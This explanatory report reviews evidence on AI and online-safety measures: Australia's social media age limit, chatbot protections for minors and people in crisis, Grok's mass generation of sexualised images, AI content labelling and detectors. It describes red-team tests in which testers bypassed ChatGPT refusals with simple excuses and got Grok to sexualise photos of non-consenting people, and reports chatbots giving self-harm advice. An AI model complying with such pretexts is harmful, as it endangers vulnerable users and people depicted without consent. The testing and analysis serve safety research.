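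The same survey found no significant change in how often children used AI chatbots. The minimum age for social media accounts does not generally apply to chatbots, but Australia introduced separate industry codes for them in March 2026. These codes require certain services, including AI companions, to check users' ages if they can produce sexual or other restricted material. Results from social media can't be assumed to apply to chatbots. A chatbot company could limit what a suspected child can see without closing the account, so counting accounts would miss much of the effect.

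Better evidence on the social media rules should follow. eSafety plans further surveys over two years, and smartphone tracking that doesn't depend on children's own reports. Barnes and colleagues plan another survey in December 2026. *Tracking mental health and cognitive changes* (Bilston, Brown and colleagues, 2026) describes a study that will measure mental health in four rounds. In September 2026 Parliament passed tougher enforcement laws, according to *Ten Months Logged Out?* (Insights, 2026), a church magazine article. Researchers will have to separate the effect of those laws from that of the original rules.

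### How much evidence to require before acting

Australia adopted its minimum age for social media before anyone had shown that removing teenagers from it would improve their health. ScienceBlog describes a review of 40 randomised experiments on reducing social media use, none of which included teenagers. *Planned Social Media Ban and Depression and Anxiety in Adolescents* (Bilston, Brown and colleagues, 2026) notes that existing reviews had found only small associations between social media use and adolescents' mental health. Whether a government should act on such limited evidence is also a central dispute in AI policy.

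*Advancing science- and evidence-based AI policy* (Bommasani, Arora and colleagues, 2025) argues that scientific evidence should guide AI policy and that policy should help produce more of it. It recommends encouraging developers to evaluate models before release, requiring them to disclose more about their safety practices, monitoring harm after release and protecting independent researchers who test AI systems. These measures are useful even to people who disagree about how dangerous AI is, because the results could prove either side wrong.

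Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) agree in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* that evidence is essential, but they warn against requiring too much of it before regulating. Tobacco and fossil fuel companies delayed action by demanding more proof. The available evidence can also be skewed, because AI companies control much of the relevant information and because familiar, easily measured harms attract more research than new or diffuse ones. The researchers therefore want governments to start with rules that reveal risks, such as requirements to register models, report incidents and have outsiders assess risks.

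The two papers agree on much of what governments should do first. They differ mainly on what governments should conclude from a lack of evidence. Casper and colleagues argue that it can result from weak regulation, so treating it as a reason to wait would reward companies for disclosing little. Bommasani and colleagues worry more that policymakers will respond to hype and adopt measures that don't work.

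Waiting for evidence can be better than acting immediately. Suppose a measure costs society 10 units a year and has a 50% chance of working. If it works, it prevents 30 units of harm a year. Adopting it immediately, and keeping it whether or not it works, has an expected net benefit of 5 units a year (0.5 × 30 − 10). Now suppose a one-year study would reveal whether the measure works. A government that waits for the study gains nothing in the first year, but then adopts the measure only if it works, for an expected net benefit of 10 units a year (0.5 × (30 − 10)). After two years, both approaches have an expected total benefit of 10 units, and from the third year waiting is ahead.

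Acting immediately is better still if the government can study the measure while it is in effect and repeal it if it fails. The expected benefit is then 5 units in the first year and 10 in each later year. But if the chance of success is 20%, acting immediately has an expected loss of 4 units in the first year, and it would be better to study the measure before adopting it, if that is possible.

The example supports Casper and colleagues' case against waiting by default, but only for measures that are reasonably promising, easy to study in use and reversible. Their historical argument is weaker because the harm from tobacco and fossil fuels turned out to be real, so these cases can't show how often early regulation would have been a mistake. A company's interest in delay also doesn't make its objection wrong, and the age-check providers' reply shows that the same is true of companies with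 the opposite interest.

Bommasani and colleagues' approach relies on disclosure rules, which produce evidence only if companies comply and someone checks what they disclose. Monitoring after release also works poorly for a rare disaster, because there may be no incidents to count before it happens. For such harms, a government has to act on indirect evidence, such as tests of what a model can do, or accept the risk.

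Acting early produced evidence in Australia. eSafety surveyed 4,121 children around the time the rules took effect, and within seven months researchers had found that many platforms were not asking for proof of age. But the government introduced the rules nationwide on a single day. This was quicker and simpler than phasing them in, though it made the law's effect on children much harder to measure. Starting in a few randomly chosen states or regions, or with randomly chosen age groups, would have given researchers a much better comparison, but it might have been hard to enforce online and unpopular with parents whose children had to wait.

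## Do chatbots protect minors and people in crisis?

People sometimes tell a chatbot about suicidal thoughts or delusions, and many users are children. The Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment* (2026) cites a survey in which 67% of 9- to 17-year-olds had used a chatbot. The Institute belongs to Common Sense Media, a US non-profit that reviews media for families. Much of the evidence on whether chatbots protect these users concerns OpenAI's ChatGPT, the chatbot the surveyed children mentioned most often.

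### The protections

According to OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* (2025), the company has trained its models since early 2023 not to give self-harm instructions and to respond supportively. If someone expresses suicidal intent, the model should refer them to a helpline, such as 988 in the US or Samaritans in the UK. Classifiers block replies that break the rules, with stricter limits for minors. ChatGPT also suggests taking a break during very long sessions.

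In September 2025, OpenAI announced in *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* that it would route some conversations showing signs of acute distress to a reasoning model, which works through a problem before answering. Such models had followed safety rules more consistently in the company's tests.

Parents can link their account to their child's, set hours when ChatGPT is unavailable and receive alerts about dangerous conversations. Human moderators review a conversation before an alert goes out, and OpenAI may contact emergency services if it can't reach the parents, according to the Cyberbullying Research Center. Since January 2026, OpenAI has also used a model that predicts a user's age from signals such as conversation topics and the times of day the user is active. ChatGPT for Teens, launched in August 2026, combines these protections with study tools and switches on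 automatically when OpenAI knows or suspects a user is under 18.

Character.AI, whose users chat with invented characters, barred under-18s from open-ended chat in November 2025. With a ban, the company doesn't have to make every reply safe for minors, but the ban only protects users the company identifies as minors.

### What OpenAI measured

In October 2025, OpenAI published *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations*, which estimates how often users show signs of a crisis and how much an update to GPT-5 improved the replies. The table shows the results.

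| | Psychosis or mania | Suicide and self-harm | Emotional reliance on AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users showing possible signs in a given week | 0.07% | 0.15% | 0.15% |
| Fall in undesired replies in real use, compared with GPT-5 in August | 65% | 65% | About 80% |
| Fall in undesired replies according to clinicians, compared with GPT-4o | 39% | 52% | 42% |
| Replies that passed an automated test, August and October versions | 27% and 92% | 77% and 91% | 50% and 97% |

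The 0.15% figure for suicide counts only users who show explicit signs of planning or intent. ChatGPT had more than a billion weekly users by September 2026, so if the share has stayed the same, about 1.5 million people a week show such signs.

Psychiatrists and psychologists graded more than 1,800 replies to difficult conversations, and agreed on whether a reply was acceptable in only 71–77% of cases. Language models graded the automated tests, which contained more than 1,000 difficult conversations for each subject. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* explains that the company built these tests around cases its existing models handled badly. This makes the failure rates much higher than in ordinary use. It can also exaggerate an improvement, because a model that sometimes fails by chance will tend to do better when retested on the cases it failed.

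The clinicians found smaller improvements than the other measurements suggest. In August, OpenAI had reported that GPT-5 gave at least 25% fewer poor replies in mental health emergencies than the older GPT-4o. A further 65% reduction would bring the total to about 74% (1 − 0.75 × 0.35), but the clinicians found a 39% reduction for psychosis and mania. The conversations differed, so the figures don't contradict each other. Automated graders may also be too lenient. *Effectiveness of Chatbots in Mental Health Screening and Assessment*, a systematic review, describes a 2025 study in which three older models rated replies to suicidal people as more appropriate than suicide experts did.

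OpenAI reported only relative reductions in bad replies in real use. A 65% reduction could mean a fall from 10% to 3.5% or from 1% to 0.35%, and the first leaves ten times as many bad replies.

### Long conversations

In August 2025, OpenAI acknowledged that its safeguards work better in short exchanges and that parts of the safety training can weaken as a conversation gets longer. For example, ChatGPT might correctly give a helpline number when someone first mentions suicide, but give an answer that violates the safeguards after many more messages. Common Sense Media also found ChatGPT less safe in long conversations.

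By October, OpenAI estimated that its latest models were over 95% reliable in a new set of difficult long conversations. The risk to a user depends on whether that figure is for whole conversations or single replies. If exactly 95% of single replies were acceptable and failures were independent, a user who received 20 replies would have about a 64% chance of getting at least one unacceptable reply (1 − 0.95^20).

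A person may also reveal the danger gradually over several conversations. OpenAI has since given ChatGPT short safety summaries of relevant earlier chats. In OpenAI's internal tests in 2026, these improved safe responses by 39% in suicide and self-harm cases on GPT-5.5 Instant, then the default model. The summaries averaged 4.34 out of 5 for factual accuracy across more than 4,000 evaluations, OpenAI reports, so some contained errors. A wrong summary could make ChatGPT treat a harmless question as a warning sign, although OpenAI found that users had no meaningful preference between ordinary chats with and without summaries.

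### Why most alerts can be wrong

Few chatbot users are in crisis, so even an accurate detector produces many false alarms. Suppose that 1,000 of a million users are in crisis, and that a detector flags 95% of them (its sensitivity) and correctly ignores 99% of everyone else (its specificity). It would flag 950 people who are in crisis and 9,990 who are not.

| | In crisis | Not in crisis | Total |
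|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 950 | 9,990 | 10,940 |
| Not flagged | 50 | 989,010 | 989,060 |
| Total | 1,000 | 999,000 | 1,000,000 |

About 91% of the alerts (9,990 of 10,940) are false alarms. Raising the sensitivity to 100% would hardly change this share, whereas raising the specificity to 99.9% would cut the number of false alarms to 999, which would still be about half of all alerts.

If human moderators reject 95% of the false alarms and keep every real case, about 500 false alerts remain alongside the 950 correct ones. But with a billion users, moderators would have to review almost 11 million flagged accounts.

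The acceptable number of false alarms depends on what the alert does. Showing a helpline number to someone who doesn't need it does little harm. Telling parents that their child may be suicidal is more serious, and a teenager who gets into trouble over a false alarm may stop confiding in anyone. A developer can therefore reasonably show the helpline at the first sign of danger but wait for stronger evidence before contacting parents.

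The same problem affects OpenAI's estimates of how many users are in crisis. In the example, the detector flags 1.1% of users although only 0.1% are in crisis, so counting flags would overstate the number in crisis elevenfold. OpenAI warns that small differences in measurement can change its figures considerably.

### Questions about suicide

Cantor, Huang and colleagues (2026) ran the largest of the independent tests discussed here, reported in *Suicide-Related Responses From AI Chatbots Through Application Programming Interfaces and Consumer-Facing Apps*. They tested ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, Grok and Llama with 30 questions that 13 clinicians had rated by how dangerous it would be to answer them. In March 2026, they asked each chatbot every question 100 times through its consumer website and 100 times through the interface that developers use to build their own products, which produced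 30,000 replies. A language model judged whether each reply answered the question directly, and its judgments matched those of human graders on 96.3% of a sample of 300.

The consumer versions directly answered 4.6% of the most dangerous questions, while the developer versions answered 24.8%. For the next most dangerous group, the figures were 48.4% and 80.1%. The protection a user gets therefore depends partly on the product around the model. A child who talks to a character in a video game may be using the developer version, with no extra safeguards except any that the game's makers have added.

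The 4.6% amounts to 138 of 3,000 replies, but 125 of those 138 answered the same question. The most dangerous group had only six questions, so a slightly different selection could have changed the percentage a lot. The consumer version was not always safer, since ChatGPT directly answered the six questions 35 times on its website and only once through the developer interface.

A direct answer is also not necessarily harmful. Someone who writes that they are having suicidal thoughts and asks for advice should get some. On Grok's website, all 100 replies to that message counted as indirect, a category that includes refusals and replies that only refer the person to a helpline. Cantor and colleagues point out that refusing to engage can itself be harmful. Ideally, a test would therefore measure how good the help is as well as how often the model withholds dangerous information.

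The researchers also counted referrals to crisis services or mental health professionals. In the two most dangerous groups of questions, 73.9% of the direct answers on the consumer websites included one. The two results together mean that about 6% of all consumer replies to these questions gave a direct answer without a referral, compared with about 18% through the developer interface. Each test was a single question, so it could not detect the weakening in long conversations.

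Apps from smaller companies may be worse. *Are artificial intelligence chatbots safe for suicide risk assessment?*, a review of 11 studies, cites one in which 48% of the commercial chatbot apps tested never directed suicidal users to emergency services. Chatbots that clinicians had helped design for this purpose did better in the review.

### ChatGPT Health

ChatGPT Health, launched in January 2026, is a version of ChatGPT for medical questions. Mount Sinai's *Research Identifies Blind Spots in AI Medical Triage* (2026) describes a test of whether it tells people to seek care urgently enough. Researchers wrote 60 scenarios, and three doctors decided how urgent each one was. The team then varied details such as the patient's race, sex and insurance to create 16 versions of each, 960 in total.

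ChatGPT Health underestimated the urgency in 52% of emergencies and overestimated it in 65% of non-urgent cases, according to AAFP's *Artificial Intelligence Health Tools for the General Public Fall Short*. It generally recognised textbook emergencies such as strokes, but in one asthma case it identified early signs of respiratory failure and still advised the patient to wait.

The tool was also supposed to display the 988 helpline when someone was at high risk of suicide. The alert appeared less reliably when users described how they planned to hurt themselves than in lower-risk cases, even though clinicians treat a specific plan as a sign of greater danger. A company that counted only how many alerts it displayed would not notice this.

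*Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (2026) argues that the test caused some of the triage errors. The chatbot had to choose one of four letters and could not ask questions, although a real user could have supplied missing details. The paper also notes that models behave differently when they choose an option than when they write freely. These are good reasons not to treat 52% as the failure rate in everyday use, but they don't obviously explain the misplaced helpline alerts, which were not among the four options.

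Another test also had chatbots choose among four levels of urgency, but its messages contained all the facts needed for the decision. *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots* (2026) reports 23 psychiatric emergencies that the chatbots rated as less urgent. If about a quarter of the cases were emergencies, the chatbots underrated roughly 6% of them. The chatbots reported high confidence in all 23 errors, so sending only low-confidence answers to a human would not have caught them.

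### Testers posing as teenagers

In August 2025, the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a campaign group, published a test of ChatGPT in which researchers posed as three 13-year-olds, one asking about self-harm, one about eating disorders and one about drugs. According to Altiorem's *Fake friend*, the researchers prepared 20 prompts for each persona, and when ChatGPT refused, they claimed the information was for a presentation or a friend. Education Week (2025) reports that ChatGPT gave advice on self-harm within two minutes, but according to PBS's *Study says ChatGPT giving teens dangerous advice on drugs, alcohol and suicide*, it also often provided helpline numbers.

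CCDH chose the prompts itself, and it wants governments to make companies like OpenAI publish risk assessments. Its test still shows that a teenager could get around the safeguards with a simple excuse, which is a serious weakness regardless of who found it. The test doesn't measure how often teenagers do this.

The Youth AI Safety Institute's test of ChatGPT for Teens had a better design because it compared ChatGPT's protections before and after the launch. Its staff ran the first round in July and early August 2026, then repeated the same prompts on the same kinds of accounts. The two rounds together used more than 4,000 prompts.

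Some of ChatGPT's protections held, including its refusal of explicit sexual roleplay, but others got worse after the launch. It failed to refer users to professional help in more than a quarter of the cases where the Institute thought it should have. *ChatGPT’s teen safeguards failed to alert parents during suicide conversations, report finds* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) reports that clinical reviewers nevertheless found much of its crisis advice sound. Age prediction also failed, as test accounts registered to adults never switched to the teen version over many days, even when the tester claimed to be 13 and ChatGPT acknowledged it.

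The main dispute is over alerts to parents. Testers discussed suicide, self-harm or eating disorders for up to an hour on more than a dozen new accounts, and no parent account received an alert. OpenAI replied that alerts start working only three hours after a parent links the accounts, so most of the testing may have ended too early. The Institute acknowledged this applied to some of its accounts but not all, according to Indiana Public Media's *ChatGPT for Teens rated unacceptable risk* (2026).

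If OpenAI is right about the delay, only the accounts linked for longer count. If there were five of these, a system that alerted parents in 45% of such cases would still have about a 5% chance of sending no alerts. The new accounts are therefore weak evidence about how often alerts fail. In broader testing, the Institute received four alerts, all for accounts with weeks of sensitive conversations. OpenAI may be waiting for repeated signs to limit false alarms, but a parent would probably expect an alert the first time a child describes a plan.

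Common Sense Media and OpenAI both have interests in the result. Common Sense Media sponsored Adam's Law, a California law that will require crisis referrals, parental alerts and age checks from July 2027, and the Institute reported that ChatGPT failed tests of all three. OpenAI also endorsed the law, and its foundation helps fund the Institute. OpenAI checked a draft of the report for factual errors but had no say over the findings.

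Even reliable alerts would reach only families who set them up. Before the test, the Youth AI Safety Institute argued in *What we still need to know about the new ChatGPT for Teens* that parental controls don't help most families because people don't understand or adopt them.

### Measuring harm to users

All the tests above measure replies, alerts or age detection, not whether fewer people hurt themselves. A better reply may well save lives, but a person can ignore a helpline number or turn to another chatbot after a refusal.

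Lawsuits concern actual harm. The parents of Adam Raine, who died by suicide at 16, allege that ChatGPT encouraged him to do it. A court has combined several mental health cases involving ChatGPT into a single proceeding in California, according to OpenAI's *Update on mental health-related work*. The courts have yet to decide these claims. Even a proven claim would establish what happened to one person, but it wouldn't show how many people a safeguard protects or fails.

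Measuring the effect on harm also requires a comparison group. According to OpenAI figures in The Indian Express' *OpenAI says teens use ChatGPT for under 15 minutes a day*, teenagers took a break or ended the chat within five minutes in nearly half of the conversations where a break reminder appeared. Many might have stopped anyway. OpenAI could check this by withholding the reminder from a random share of similar conversations.

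A trial would need about 10 million people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a 10% reduction in suicides over one year. This assumes the US suicide rate in 2023, when about 49,000 people died by suicide, or roughly 15 per 100,000. A trial would be more practical if it measured a more common outcome. If 1% of a high-risk group needed hospital treatment for self-harm each year, a trial with about 35,000 people per group could detect a fall to 0.8%. Researchers could also ask users a few days later whether they had contacted a helpline or told someone they trusted, although this would again measure a step towards safety rather than the harm itself.

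Such a trial would need the developer's cooperation, because only the developer can decide which users get which safeguard. It would also need users' consent to link their chat accounts to health records, and the people who agree may differ from those most at risk. Giving one group no protection would be unethical, but researchers could compare two reasonable versions of a safeguard, such as a helpline number alone and the same number with an offer to contact a friend.

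OpenAI also introduced the features of ChatGPT for Teens in stages. If teenagers had received them in a random order, those still waiting would have formed a comparison group without losing any protection they already had.

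## Do limits on image generators and labels on AI content work?

Limits on image generators are meant to stop people from making harmful pictures, and labels are meant to tell viewers that a picture or video came from AI. In January 2026, journalists and researchers tested the limits on image generation by Grok, a chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, as they took effect. xAI also owns the social network X, where users could ask Grok's public account to alter a photo and post the result.

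### Millions of images in nine days

In late December 2025, users began asking Grok's account to undress women and children in real photos, put them in bikinis or pose them sexually. Requests surged after 31 December, when Musk shared a Grok picture of himself in a bikini. *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* (Conger, Freedman and Thompson, 2026), a New York Times analysis, reports that Grok posted more than 4.4 million images from that day to 8 January. That was about 14 times as many as in the previous nine days.

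The journalists used two AI models, and checked some results manually, to estimate conservatively that 41% of the images, or 1.8 million, sexualised women. CCDH, the campaign group that had also tested ChatGPT, took a random sample of 20,000 images from a slightly longer period. It estimated that Grok had made about three million sexualised images of men, women and children, including more than 23,000 of children. The estimate for children is based on 101 images in the sample, so sampling error alone gives a range of roughly 19,000 to 28,000.

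CCDH counted anyone in underwear or swimwear as sexualised. Both estimates are based on what the pictures showed, not whether the person had consented, so they could include pictures like Musk's of himself. Even so, the numbers were very large. Conger and colleagues compare them with one of the largest forums for fake images of real people, which hosted 43,000 sexual deepfake videos at its peak.

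### The restrictions of 9 and 14 January

By 9 January, Grok was replying to users on X that they needed a paid subscription to generate or edit images. The separate Grok app still made images for free, according to Bloomberg Law's *XAI Limits Grok Images After Uproar Over Sexualized Content* (2026). Conger and colleagues found that the paywall significantly reduced the number of Grok images on X, but it did not restrict what paying users' images could show.

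On 14 January, X announced that nobody could use the Grok account to edit images of real people to show them in revealing clothing such as bikinis any more. This applied to all users worldwide, according to The Media Leader's *Ofcom investigation ‘remains ongoing’ as X claims to have restricted Grok use*. X also said it would stop users from generating such images where they are illegal. Afterwards, the account ignored most requests for bikinis but still produced leotards and one-piece swimsuits. Grok's app and website continued to make sexual content in private.

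The European non-profit AI Forensics found the same gap on 19 January, when it analysed 2,000 user conversations with Grok and an "overwhelming" majority showed nudity or sexual activity. Desmarais, in *Elon Musk's Grok still being used to generate explicit images*, reports that users could avoid the restrictions through Grok's website or its image tool, Grok Imagine. Before the limits, AI Forensics' *Grok Generating Flood of Sexualized Images of Women and Minors* (2026) had found people in minimal clothing in 53% of the public account's images. These results don't show that the problem grew, because the earlier one covers public posts and the later one covers conversations with the chatbot.

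Some tests had better results for xAI. Grok refused a request for a sexual image from Euronews, which published Desmarais's article, and replied that xAI had blocked such pictures. But a single refusal is weak evidence, and a chatbot's description of its own safeguards is even weaker evidence. A reporter for The Verge found that Grok readily undressed him in photos of himself, on the app, the website and X's chatbot interface. Engadget's *Grok, which maybe stopped undressing women without their consent, still undresses men* suggests that the new limits may have protected only women.

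### The Reuters retest

Nine Reuters reporters, six men and three women in the US and the UK, tested Grok more systematically and published the results on 3 February in *Despite new curbs, Elon Musk’s Grok at times produces sexualized images*. They uploaded photos of themselves and one another, fully clothed, and asked the chatbot to show the person in sexually provocative or humiliating poses. They invented stories in which the person was a friend, colleague or stranger who had not consented. The Irish Examiner's reprint, *Grok still produces sexualized images*, gives the counts.

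| | 14–16 January | 27–28 January |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts | 55 | 43 |
| Prompts that produced sexualised images | 45 (82%) | 29 (67%) |

In 31 of the 45 successful prompts in the first round, the reporter had warned Grok that the person was particularly vulnerable. In 17, the reporter had written that the images would be used to degrade the person. Grok did not produce the requested images in 24 cases across the two rounds, but it described the request as inappropriate in only seven of them. In others it gave no reply, showed an error message or generated a picture of somebody else.

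The fall from 82% to 67% may mean that xAI tightened the chatbot's safeguards between the rounds, but neither xAI nor X would say. If nothing had changed, a difference at least that large would occur by chance about one time in ten. The test also had no round before 14 January, so it can't show whether the chatbot had become stricter since December.

The reporters gave the same or nearly the same prompts to three other products that were already available, OpenAI's ChatGPT, Google's Gemini and Meta's Llama, and all three declined to produce any images. Grok's results therefore can't be explained by a technical limit that every developer faced.

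The restrictions on X had some effect. Reuters found that Grok's public account no longer produced sexualised images in such large numbers. This matters to the people in the pictures, because a public post can spread quickly and humiliate them in front of strangers. But some of the decline might have happened anyway as users lost interest, and some users may have moved to the app and website, where outsiders can't easily count the pictures people make in private.

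New limits also do not remove images already online. Of the sexualised images of children in CCDH's sample, 29% were still accessible on X on 15 January, according to Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images*. Even after X removed a post, the image stayed available to anyone with its direct web address.

Problems continued for months. NCOSE (2026), a US campaign group against sexual exploitation, cites an NBC News investigation from April that found dozens of AI-generated sexual images and videos. In June, journalists found sexualised deepfakes of famous women on Grok's website, and the material disappeared shortly after they asked about it, according to IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge*. These findings show that the safeguards still sometimes failed, but not how often.

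### What regulators did

Ofcom (2026), the UK's online safety regulator, opened an investigation into X on 12 January. It welcomed the new restrictions three days later but kept the case open. In February, Ofcom explained that current law limits what it can do about standalone chatbots, as Digital Watch's *Ofcom expands scrutiny of X over Grok deepfake concerns* reports. The law and xAI's own restrictions were therefore both weakest outside the public feed.

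The case was still open in October, according to Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026). Ofcom had found that, under certain conditions, accounts without a verified age could see pornography on X, and X fixed the fault. The fix was an improvement, but it was unrelated to the reports about Grok. Ofcom then set aside the child-protection part of its investigation to focus on illegal content. If it finds a violation, it can fine X up to £18 million or 10% of X's worldwide revenue, whichever is greater.

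The European Commission opened its own investigation into X on 26 January under the Digital Services Act, which requires very large platforms to assess and reduce the risks they create. Nairametrics' *EU launches new investigation into X over sexual deepfakes* (2026) reports that the Commission is examining, among other things, whether X submitted a risk assessment before adding Grok's functions to the platform. The Commission had not reached a decision by 3 December.

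Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act*, examined the three legally required annual risk reports that X had already published. None of them assessed Grok, the part of X's service that caused the scandal, and one classified the spread of child sexual abuse material as a "low risk item". Vergnolle doubts that adding new laws is better than enforcing the Digital Services Act.

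Since 2 December 2026, the EU's AI Act has banned AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material, or realistic images of an identifiable person's intimate parts or sexual activities without that person's explicit consent. Developers must also build in adequate safeguards against such material, according to *EU ban on AI nudification apps takes effect* (Kitson, 2026). Fines can reach €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover.

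On the first day of the EU's ban on sexualized deepfakes, nine of the ten most popular undressing websites in the EU were still accessible. UA.News' *EU ban on sexualized deepfakes takes effect* attributes this count to a German think tank and adds that Austria, Belgium and Croatia had not yet appointed authorities to enforce the Act. The first-day count gives researchers a baseline for later counts, but it can't show whether the ban works. The Commission asked Google, Apple and Meta what they were doing about undressing apps on their services, according to The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026).

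The ban may not cover much of what Grok posted in January. A picture of someone in a bikini doesn't necessarily show intimate parts or sexual activity, and the Commission's guidelines on interpreting the ban are still a draft. The US has a similar problem with its Take It Down law, which is meant to protect people from abusive AI-generated images. The law could cover full nudity or explicit sex acts, but the Reuters reporters did not ask for either.

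### How a label reaches the viewer

Labels would have done little for the people in these pictures. Labels are meant to prevent deception, and viewers could already tell that AI had made the pictures because Grok's own account posted them.

Viewers see a label only if the generator marks the file and the platform reads the mark and shows a notice. Generators use two kinds of mark. One is metadata, which is information stored in the file about where it came from and how it has been edited. The main standard is Content Credentials, developed by an industry group, the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA). The other is a watermark, a pattern in the picture, sound or text itself that software can detect but people can't perceive. Google's version is SynthID.

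Metadata and watermarks can support each other. A screenshot doesn't copy a file's metadata, but a watermark in the picture can survive. Software can sometimes use the watermark's identifier to recover the original metadata, according to heise online's *Finally uniform AI labeling*. Neither mark is reliable against someone who wants to deceive people. Indicator, an online publication about digital deception, notes that some websites already claim to remove SynthID watermarks, and people can also choose a generator that doesn't mark its output.

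At the second step, a platform may not read the format that the generator uses. IPTC (2026), a standards body for the news industry, found several such mismatches. Meta AI recorded the origin of its images in IPTC's metadata format, which LinkedIn did not read. OpenAI and Google used different versions of C2PA metadata, and Pinterest could read only OpenAI's. Instagram seemed to ignore C2PA metadata, although its owner, Meta, sits on the C2PA's steering committee.

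A platform that reads the mark may not show it to users. Andy Parsons, who works on C2PA at Adobe, told Indicator that many platforms only use the information internally. Others display it where few people will look. Indicator reported, for instance, that Google announced a disclosure for AI-made advertisements but put it behind a three-dot menu.

### Indicator's audits

Indicator tested the whole labelling process by posting AI-generated images and videos and counting how many received a label. In its first audit, published in October 2025, it put 516 posts on Instagram, LinkedIn, Pinterest, TikTok and YouTube over three weeks. The platforms correctly labelled 169, or 33%. Pinterest did best, labelling 55% correctly. Google and Meta regularly failed to label content from their own generators, and TikTok labelled only videos made with its own tool. Meta, Pinterest and TikTok did not dispute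 the findings.

For Indicator's second audit, in March 2026, Alexios Mantzarlis made more than 200 images and videos with tools from Google, Meta and OpenAI and posted them on the same five platforms. The table combines his totals with IPTC's account of which generators each platform recognised. A dash means neither source gives a result.

| Platform | Share labelled | OpenAI | Google | Meta AI |
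|---|---|---|---|---|
| LinkedIn | 67% | Yes | Yes | No |
| Pinterest | 67% | Yes | No | Yes |
| YouTube | About 50% | Yes | – | No |
| TikTok | About a third | – | – | No |
| Instagram | 14% (15 of 105 images) | – | – | Some |

LinkedIn and Pinterest each recognised two of the three generators, which fits their score of 67%. Each missed nearly everything from one company, so it might get close to 100% on this test if it could read one more format. The pattern had exceptions, because the device Mantzarlis uploaded from also affected the results.

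Every platform except Instagram labelled a larger share in March than in October. Some of this improvement is probably real, since Google had begun to add C2PA metadata more consistently. But the size of the change is uncertain because the two audits used different mixes of content. For example, only the October audit included videos from TikTok's own tool. If half of the items on Pinterest in March had come from Google instead of about a third, Pinterest's score would have been around 50%, below its October result, even though the platform worked the same way.

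Both audits also tested the platforms on fairly easy cases, because the generators were well known and most of their developers had promised to mark their output. The share of deceptive AI content that gets a label is probably lower than the audits suggest, although neither audit measured it.

### Detectors for the public

A viewer who sees no label can try a detector, a tool that checks a file for a particular company's marks. In August 2026, new laws in California and the EU began requiring many developers to provide detectors. Indicator and the human rights organisation WITNESS then looked for detectors from 13 companies with many users, including Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Indicator's *AI generators are now required to offer detection tools* reports that seven did not appear to have one. Among the other six, only one company's detector recognised all the test images from its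 own generator.

Ordinary editing can defeat a detector. Reuters cropped 40 Meta AI images to between a third and a half of their original size, and Meta's detector then missed 22 of them, according to Indicator. Errors in the software around a detector can also produce wrong answers. Lead Stories' *Google Gemini SynthID detector confuses results within same chat* (2026) reports that when users uploaded several files in the same chat, Gemini seemed to repeat its answer about the first file. Google fixed this fault.

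Most detectors recognise only their own company's marks, so a negative result doesn't show that a picture is real. Someone checking an unknown image would have to try one tool after another, and still couldn't check for generators that have no detector. This has improved a little since OpenAI and the audio company ElevenLabs decided to adopt SynthID, because one kind of mark can now identify content from several companies.

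### Whether a label changes what people believe

Even when a label appears, viewers may not notice it or may misunderstand it. They may also draw conclusions about content that has no label. IPTC quotes Maurice Jakesch, a social scientist at Bauhaus-University Weimar, warning that incomplete labelling "may have unexpected consequences on online trust".

A missing label is weak evidence that an image is real if platforms label AI images at the rate found in Indicator's first audit. Suppose that 60 of the 300 images in someone's feed are AI-generated and the platform labels a third of those, or 20. Of the 280 unlabeled images, 40 are AI-generated. A missing label therefore lowers the chance that an image is AI-generated only from 20% to about 14%, and a viewer who treats it as proof that a picture is real would be wrong about one time in seven.

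Labelling only some AI images could have no net benefit if it makes viewers trust unlabelled images more. Suppose misleading AI images convince 50% of viewers on average when none are labelled, and a label reduces this to 30%. If the platform labels a third of the images, the average falls to about 43%. But if viewers start to trust unlabelled images more, so that those convince 60%, the average returns to 50%. Even with this added trust, labelling two thirds of the images would lower the average to 40%.

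These numbers are made up, but a randomised trial could measure the real ones. It would show different groups the same posts, with labels on all, some or none of the AI content, and ask people which posts they believed and which they would share. The trial would need to include true posts to check whether labels also make people doubt accurate information. It would also need to measure belief and sharing separately, because people sometimes share pictures they know are fake.

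### What the labelling laws require

Under the EU's AI Act, developers of image, video and audio generators must give their systems' output a mark that software can read. Systems on the market before 2 August 2026 had until 2 December to comply, and fines for violations can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover (Jarovsky, 2026, *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*). The 82 developers that signed the relevant part of a voluntary EU code also agreed to provide a detector. Since August, the California AI Transparency Act has required generators that are accessible in the state and have at least a million users to provide a public detector.

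Both of Indicator's labelling audits took place before these duties applied, so they can't show the laws' effects. Labelling improved between October and March, while marking was still voluntary in both places, though companies knew the laws were coming. Repeating the March audit with the same generators, platforms and upload devices would show whether labelling has improved since then. Separating the effects of the two laws would be harder because they took effect on the same day.

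The duty to mark content may also have a limited effect by itself, because many of the failures in March involved files that already carried a mark that the platform did not read. A rule that applies only to generators would not require platforms to read those marks.

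## Do bias corrections and bias-audit laws reduce discrimination?

Discrimination by an automated tool can usually be detected only by comparing its results across groups of people. Developers can use such comparisons to find and correct bias before release. Governments can also require companies to publish such comparisons, hoping that publicity will lead to fairer tools. Amsterdam tried the first approach with a tool for checking welfare applications, and New York City has tried the second with hiring software.

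### Smart Check's precautions

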